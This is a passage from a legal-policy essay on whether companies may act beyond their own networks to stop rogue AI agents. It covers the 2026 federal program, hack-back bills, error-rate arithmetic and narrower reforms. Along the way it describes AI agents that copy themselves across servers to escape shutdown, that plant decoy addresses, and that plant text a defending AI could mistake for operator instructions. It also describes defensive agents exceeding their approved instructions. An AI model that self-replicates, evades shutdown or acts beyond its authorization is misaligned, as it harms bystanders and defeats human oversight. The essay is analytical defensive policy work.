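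A delay of a day matters a great deal against an agent that moves between servers, though it may not matter against a gang that has used the same servers for months. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, transfers took about 54 minutes on average. At that pace, an agent could move about 27 times in the 24 hours after a company submitted its package. A real agent would probably be slower, but even one move a day could make an approval for a single server useless.

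The directors could approve broader packages, because the memorandum requires approval for each package but does not define how much a package may contain. One package might cover a particular AI agent on any foreign server where it appears, with a list of permitted commands. Before each step, software could check that the new address was outside the United States, much as the FBI checked the location of computers before it deleted PlugX. However, an address does not reliably show who controls a machine, and nobody would have checked whether another agency was using the server. A broad package would be faster, but it would give up some of the protection the approval process was meant to provide.

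The memorandum also directs the National Coordination Center to use automation "wherever appropriate". Software could fill in templates and search for conflicts within minutes, but a director still has to give written approval. The wait could depend mainly on whether someone authorized to approve the operation is available overnight.

Companies could use their own AI agents to act faster once they have approval, but this would put their legal protection at risk. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that goes beyond its instructions is by definition outside government supervision, and that the company could be liable for what it does. Crowell & Moring similarly expects autonomous tools to outpace human oversight, which could cause a company to forfeit its bond. A careful company would restrict its agent to the approved servers and commands, but the agent would then have to stop whenever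 its target moved somewhere the package did not cover.

### What companies may still do without approval

The memorandum leaves companies' existing rights in place, and the procedures must make clear that participating companies may still conduct "other lawful defensive cyber operations otherwise permitted to them". It does not amend the 2015 act, which a president cannot do by memorandum. The own-network limit therefore still applies to everyone, except to a participating company when it is carrying out an approved operation.

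A security contractor that joins the program will have to keep its work under the program separate from its work under the 2015 act. Under the act, it may remove an AI agent from the hospital's servers with the hospital's written consent and without federal approval. If its staff follow the agent's connection to a foreign server, they need written approval from the directors before entering that server. Their contract with the government does not protect them if they enter without that approval.

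The National Coordination Center has also started a project, separate from the August program, that relies on rights companies already have. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November the center launched a Threat Disruption Center, where investigators quickly pass intelligence to private companies. The companies can then pause payments, take down malicious domains or ban accounts under their own terms of service, while the government handles prosecutions and court-authorized seizures. The project carries out a March 2026 executive order against cybercrime and fraud.

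The Threat Disruption Center is for scams and sextortion, but the same arrangement would work better against a rogue AI than the August program does. A cloud provider can suspend an account that is attacking a hospital without first establishing that a foreign group, or any person, controls it.

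## Should companies be allowed to act beyond their own networks?

A victim that wants to stop an AI agent on someone else's machine needs help from the owner, the host, the developer, a court or the government. Some lawmakers and security specialists would rather let victims act on their own. Their best-known proposals are more cautious than the phrase "hacking back" suggests, and it is not clear that any of them would have let the hospital shut down the agent on the accounting firm's server.

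### What the proposals would permit

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (U.S. Congress, 2017) in October 2017. It did not pass, and he reintroduced it almost unchanged in 2019 (U.S. Congress, 2019). The bill would have exempted one technique from the CFAA entirely. A company could have planted a beacon in its own files to report the location of anyone who stole them, as long as the beacon did not destroy data, disable the thief's computer or open a way into it.

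For bolder measures, the bill offered a defense to criminal charges. The victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" could have entered the attacker's computer to gather information, in order to identify the attacker to the authorities, disrupt the continuing attack or study the attacker's methods. The defense did not cover a victim who:

- intentionally destroyed or disabled information on another owner's computer, unless the information belonged to the victim;
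- recklessly caused injury or serious financial loss, or endangered public health or safety;
- intentionally caused a lasting and damaging disruption of someone's internet connection;
- affected certain government computers, such as those used for national security;
- intentionally gained remote access to an "intermediary computer", or did more there than the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack.

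The bill would have required the victim to notify an FBI task force beforehand, name the target, and explain how it would preserve evidence and protect intermediary computers. The victim would not have needed the FBI's approval, but would have had to wait for an acknowledgment, for which the bill set no deadline. Americans whose computers the victim entered could still have sued. The defense would have expired after two years. The 2019 bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019).

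The bill's main distinction was between the attacker's computer and an intermediary computer, and the accounting firm's server could have counted as either. An intermediary computer was one that the attacker used to launch or hide the attack but did not own or primarily control. If the firm still ran its payroll on the server, it arguably kept primary control, and the hospital could have looked around only enough to trace the attack. If the agent had locked the firm out, the hospital could have argued that the server was now the attacker's computer. A prosecutor would have replied that the bill defined an attacker as "a person or an entity", which may not include an AI. In either case, the hospital could not have deleted the agent's files, because the files did not belong to the hospital.

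Another proposal would revive the letter of marque, a government commission that once let private ships capture enemy ships and goods. The Constitution lets Congress grant such letters, but the federal government has issued none since the War of 1812, apart from a case involving a blimp in World War II, according to *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (Office of Congressman David Schweikert, 2025). Schweikert's bill, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would let the president commission private parties to use "all means reasonably necessary" to seize people and property outside the United States. The targets would be anyone the president determines is a member of a cybercrime enterprise or conspired with one. Each commission would require a bond.

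Schweikert's office describes licensed operators who recover stolen assets and disrupt criminals online. The bill's text is much broader, since it covers seizing people and isn't limited to computers. It would still be of little use against a rogue AI, because a rogue AI is neither an individual nor a foreign government, and it would not reach the accounting firm's server in Ohio. FastDemocracy's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025) records no action after August 15, 2025, when the House sent the bill to its Foreign Affairs Committee.

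The idea of private hackers working for the state has since gained support. In July, Waterman (2026) reported in *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* that a Senate committee had approved a pilot program for private-sector hacking. The 2026 program followed in August, and commentators soon called its participants privateers, as Hardy (2026) noted in *Missed the Marque*. The label is misleading because the companies need written approval for each operation.

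*Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report by a task force at George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, had suggested a more gradual approach that ranks techniques by risk. Low-risk techniques include sharing warnings, setting decoys and hunting for intruders on one's own network. Beacons and intelligence gathering in criminal forums carry moderate risk. Higher-risk techniques include botnet takedowns, missions to recover stolen data, and "white-hat ransomware", which would encrypt stolen files on a third party's machine and tell its owner to call the police. Companies could use these only in close cooperation with the government, and the report advises against recovery missions even then, because a thief has probably made copies. Hacking back to disrupt or destroy an outside system would remain illegal unless a government delegated its authority.

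The task force's leaders wanted the Justice Department to announce which measures it would not prosecute. They also wanted Congress to reconsider any wording in the CFAA and the 2015 act that prohibits low- and medium-risk measures. They suggested licensing some security firms to do more, and requiring those firms to pay for damage to third parties if they misidentified an attacker. Under this scheme, the hospital could trace the agent and warn the accounting firm, but it would need the government's authority to enter the server and shut down the agent.

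### The case for wider powers

Supporters of all three proposals complain that there are too few police. According to Graves's bill, there were 165 federal prosecutions for computer fraud in 2017. Schweikert's office cited more than 859,000 complaints to the FBI about internet crime in 2024, and $16 billion in losses. The shortage is real, though the comparison is loose, since many of those complaints concern scams rather than break-ins, and one botnet takedown can stop thousands of attacks without a trial. Hoffman and Levite (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Defense*, concluded that governments with limited capacity need to develop a legitimate space for active defense by companies.

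Another argument is speed, since a company watching its own network can react long before an outside agency has read its report. Roberto Baldoni argues in *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) that autonomous agents can spread across networks and borders faster than a government can assemble its defenses, so the defense has to work at a comparable speed.

Companies also have much of the necessary skill and equipment. Baldoni thinks it would be wasteful for governments to duplicate technology that the private sector has already built. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security cites a 2014 coalition, including Microsoft, Cisco and Symantec, that removed an allegedly Chinese-backed hacking group's tools from 43,000 computers. The coalition relied largely on security software that the computers' owners already ran, so its success is better evidence for acting with owners' consent than for breaking into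 computers.

Some supporters add that companies are already hacking back. According to eWeek's *U.S. Lawmakers File Bill to Enable Businesses to Pursue Cyber Criminals*, Graves's office acknowledged that most of the techniques in his bill were illegal but thought that skilled defenders were already using them. In 2013 the FBI investigated whether American banks had disabled servers in Iran that were attacking them, and nobody faced charges. The Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017) describes a growing gray market for aggressive defense. Legalizing some of this work could bring it into the open, where officials could set standards for it. But the same facts could equally justify enforcing the existing law, and although they show that some companies want these powers, they don't show that using them makes anyone safer.

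### The case for keeping the limit

Nick Carr, who ran Microsoft's intelligence work on cybercrime for almost four years, worries most about mistaken identity. In posts quoted in Coker's *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), he wrote that few organizations can repeatedly identify criminals correctly, and that some government agencies can't either. Carr was commenting on the 2026 program, which he thought could reduce the problem if it improved attribution, but a victim acting alone would not have the program's help.

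Nuala O'Connor, who then led the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-chaired the George Washington task force but wrote a partial dissent. She wanted the law to forbid any unauthorized access to another owner's computer, whatever the defender intended. She argued that a defender's mistake can harm someone who is already a victim, and cited Microsoft's attempt to take down two botnets that used No-IP, a service that gives computers stable internet names. Microsoft cut off about 5 million people for two days, and O'Connor put the collateral damage at 99.8 percent. Microsoft had a court order, which a judge had granted without hearing from No-IP.

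Escalation is the main concern abroad. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security researcher whom Coker also quotes, warned that operations against criminals could damage systems linked to a foreign state and lead to conflict between governments. In *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, Roussey (2026) calls private hack-backs unacceptable from France's point of view, and an American statute would not change French law.

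A counterattack can also destroy evidence. Graves evidently accepted this, because his bill required victims to tell the FBI in advance how they would preserve it. A company under attack has a strong reason to stop the damage before it worries about preserving evidence for a trial.

Opponents have the stronger argument about bystanders, and supporters have the stronger one about police numbers. Before AI agents, a person could reasonably have favored a small, supervised experiment like the one in Graves's bill.

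### When the target is a rogue AI

AI strengthens the arguments about speed and police numbers. A model that copies itself to a new machine every hour, as one did in the experiment by Air and colleagues, will usually be gone before an investigator opens a case. But the hospital can protect itself without entering the accounting firm's server. It can block the server on its own network within seconds, and if the agent floods its connection, the hospital's internet provider can filter the traffic. Shutting down the agent would mostly protect the next victim. That is a good reason for someone to have the power to do it, but it isn't obvious that this should be the hospital, which is in a hurry and has no duty to the accounting firm.

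Active defense loses most of its deterrent effect against a rogue AI. The George Washington task force hoped it would raise attackers' costs until they gave up, but no threat of prison or lost profit can influence a program that nobody directs, and wiping a stolen server costs the program's developer nothing. The law could still deter the developer, which is a person or company. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the problem to owning a tiger and leaving the cage unlocked. Clearer rules for developers could avoid the difficulty of proving intent under the CFAA, but a right to hack hijacked servers would not.

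Copies of a rogue AI may also survive a strike, though experts disagree about which models could copy themselves. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that humans could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, put the chance of that at zero for Anthropic's most capable models, since they need machines that "are functionally supercomputers". Johnson (2026) reports both views in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Tait's hardware argument is strong for the largest models, but much smaller open-weight models have already copied themselves in tests.

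Hacking back seems to achieve little under either view. If Tait is right about the agent, its model is in a data center, and the hospital would destroy only a relay that the agent could replace. If the agent runs on a small model that has spread, the hospital would remove only one of many copies. A strike would be most useful in the short period when a self-contained agent has reached one machine but has not yet spread, though a victim would rarely know that it was in that period.

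A company that broke into a machine to stop a rogue AI would nearly always be breaking into the machine of another victim. Unlike a criminal gang, a rogue AI has no servers of its own. It might rent one with stolen money, but that server would belong to a cloud provider, which could suspend it. A company has the strongest need to break in when no provider is involved and the machine's owner can't be reached, and such a machine most likely belongs to a small business or a household.

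Identification becomes easier in one way, because the hospital could stop a process without knowing who started it, whereas Carr was concerned with finding out who is behind a crime. The hospital would need to know only which machine the agent was using. This is still hard when an agent works through many short-lived machines and public websites, as the agents at Hugging Face did, and the agent can interfere with the search. For example, it might leave a configuration file on the hospital's network that names a dialysis clinic's server as its command and control server. A human investigator might wonder why the agent had left the address in plain view, but software with orders to act within seconds might attack the clinic. The agent could also plant text that a defending AI mistakes for an instruction from its own operators.

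A rogue AI also changes the risk of escalation. No government is likely to retaliate on behalf of a program it does not control, but the government of the country where the server is located would still see an American company breaking in, and might not believe the explanation. Automated defenders could also attack each other without any criminal taking part. If the hospital's software entered the accounting firm's server, the firm's security software would detect an intrusion from the hospital. If the law let both companies strike back, the firm's software could then attack the hospital.

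Evidence matters more when nobody knows where an agent came from. The agent's logs may identify its model, and therefore the only company that can switch it off. Hugging Face used logs from the agents' launch point to reconstruct what had happened. A defender that wiped such a machine to stop one attack might prolong all the others by destroying the logs needed to find that company.

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes safeguards for companies that use AI agents in operations for the government. These safeguards include testing the agents on realistic simulated networks, monitoring them as they work, building in a way to shut them down, keeping records that nobody can alter, and choosing only targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. A victim acting alone would need the same safeguards, which few hospitals could afford.

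### How small error rates add up

Suppose Congress let companies' software shut down attacking programs on outside machines without a person approving each action. To use invented numbers, if 2,000 companies took part and each company's software acted five times a day, there would be 10,000 actions a day. If 1 percent of them targeted a machine that had nothing to do with any attack, there would be 100 such errors a day, or 36,500 a year.

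Better software would help, but the numbers stay uncomfortable:

| Share of counter-actions that hit an uninvolved machine | Wrong machines per day | Wrong machines per year | Chance that a given company makes at least one mistake in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 36,500 | Over 99.9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 10 | 3,650 | 84 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1 | 365 | 17 percent |

The last column is calculated from the 1,825 counter-actions each company takes in a year. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a company's chance of getting all of them right is 0.999 to the power of 1,825, or about 16 percent.

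That calculation is too optimistic because it treats each mistake as independent. Many companies buy the same security products and exchange the same warnings. If one company wrongly reported the dialysis clinic's address as an agent's server, the fast sharing that makes the 2015 act useful would spread the mistake, and 2,000 companies could attack the clinic within minutes.

Even a 1 percent limit on wrong targets would be hard to meet, because innocent machines far outnumber attacking ones. Suppose 10 million outside machines contact these companies every day and 10,000 of them are attacking. If the software catches every attacker but wrongly flags one innocent machine in 1,000, it flags 9,990 innocent machines, so about half of its targets are innocent. To keep wrong targets to 1 percent, it could flag only about one innocent machine in 100,000. The George Washington task force would have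 required "near certainty" before a defender acted. That standard might be enough for a few decisions that lawyers and executives review, but software that acts 10,000 times a day needs a numerical limit on errors.

The table also leaves out most of the innocent people affected. If four in five of the correctly identified machines were hijacked, the software would enter about 7,900 victims' computers on a day when it made 100 mistakes. If it broke something important on one in 500 of them, about 16 owners a day would suffer serious damage even though the software had found the right machine.

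Mistakes do much less harm inside a company's own network. If the hospital's firewall wrongly blocks the dialysis clinic, the clinic can't reach the hospital until somebody notices. That may be serious, but the clinic's machines keep working, and one command reverses the block. A company can therefore let software act quickly on its own network, using evidence far too weak to justify entering someone else's computer. This is the best practical argument for limiting companies to their own networks, and automation strengthens it.

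### Narrower changes

Several smaller reforms would let those already allowed to act do so faster. As a guiding principle, Baldoni suggests that governments set thresholds in advance at which providers may take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as suspending an agent or revoking its access. Entering an adversary's or another country's systems would still require government authorization.

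Cloud providers could get standing consent from customers through a standard contract clause, without any new law. The clause would let the provider, or a security firm it appoints, isolate a customer's virtual server and copy the attacker's logs when there is good evidence that an intruder controls the server. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security recommended in 2016 that industry groups look at how service providers could use the access their contracts already give them. Standing consent is probably the easiest reform. But customers rarely read standard terms, and a broad clause could become an excuse to search their files. A clause limited to isolating the server and preserving evidence would provide most of the benefit. It would not help with the accounting firm's server if the firm kept it in its own office.

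Congress could also require hosts to answer verified reports within hours, though it should not require them to suspend service. At present a host may ignore a hospital's complaint all weekend. Under the new duty, a host might have four hours to check a report and then either act or explain why it had not. "Verified" would have to mean that the host can confirm who sent the report and has enough evidence to check it. Knowingly false reports should carry a penalty. Congress would probably have to exempt very small hosts, which have nobody on duty at night, and an agent could take advantage of that exemption. Businesses that like the 2015 act as it is would also oppose the duty, because it would break with the act's voluntary design.

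A liability shield would fill a gap in the 2015 act by protecting hosts that act in good faith on a verified report but suspend the wrong customer. US copyright law similarly generally protects an online service that removes material in good faith after a complaint. It also requires the service to notify the user and makes anyone who knowingly files a false complaint liable for damages. A shield for suspending servers should likewise require prompt notice to the customer and a quick way to appeal. It should last only a few days without a court order, and should not cover a host that erases data when isolating the server would have been enough.

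The duty and the shield work best together. A host with only the duty could be penalized if it waited and sued if it acted. It could still leave the complaint unread if it had only the shield, and it would have little reason to check the evidence carefully when it did act. The shield would need an exception for servers on which lives depend, such as those of an emergency dispatcher. The host should have to telephone these customers before it disconnects anything.

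Faster court orders would help where the host refuses or the owner can't be found. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Legislative Proposals* (2022) included a measure to strengthen the government's power to take down botnets, and the George Washington task force wanted quicker and more transparent procedures. Because most of the delay comes before a case reaches a judge, faster hearings alone would save little time. An order that still applied when an agent moved to new addresses would help more. A judge could approve a description of the agent and a short list of permitted steps, and require a report on every machine affected. The No-IP case shows the danger of going too fast. If judges are to decide within hours, after hearing from only one side, the order should expire within days and the applicant should pay for damage to bystanders.

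All four changes would work mainly inside the United States, and none would shut down an agent on a foreign host that ignores complaints. The case for going beyond one's own network is strongest against such an agent, but a mistake there could become an international incident, so the power should stay with governments and those who work under their direction. If Congress wants private companies to help, it would do better to let them act against AI systems without a human principal under a supervised program than to let each victim decide for itself whether to act.

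### Would better defenses be enough?

Some security professionals doubt that rogue AI requires any new powers. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson that businesses should concentrate on hardening their systems, and that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed to familiar controls, such as monitoring AI agents and limiting their permissions. Even Graves's bill stated that strong passwords, training and regular updates could prevent many attacks.

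They are right that the next dollar should go to closing basic security gaps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained their launch point through an application that had no password, and they used working access tokens that people had left in public. If every owner closed such gaps, a rogue AI would have far fewer places to run, and no company would have to enter anyone else's computer.

Not every machine will be secured. The hospital can pay for its own security but not for the accounting firm's, and the firm has little reason to spend money on preventing attacks against hospitals. If 99.9 percent of 100 million machines were secure, an agent would still have 100,000 to choose from. Attackers can also get into a careful owner's machines through a flaw that nobody knew about, and *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that OpenAI's agents found and used several of these in July. Some legal commentators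 would make careless owners pay when attackers use their machines, which would give owners more reason to secure them. But a plaintiff would have to prove that the owner owed strangers a duty of care and that the carelessness caused the harm, and both would often be difficult.

Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has made a related objection to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a botnet capable of taking over the entire internet. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would survive or escape law enforcement. That is a fair criticism of the prediction, but it depends on police and network operators finding the infected machines and disconnecting them in time. Standing consent, prompt answers from hosts and faster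 court orders would make that easier.
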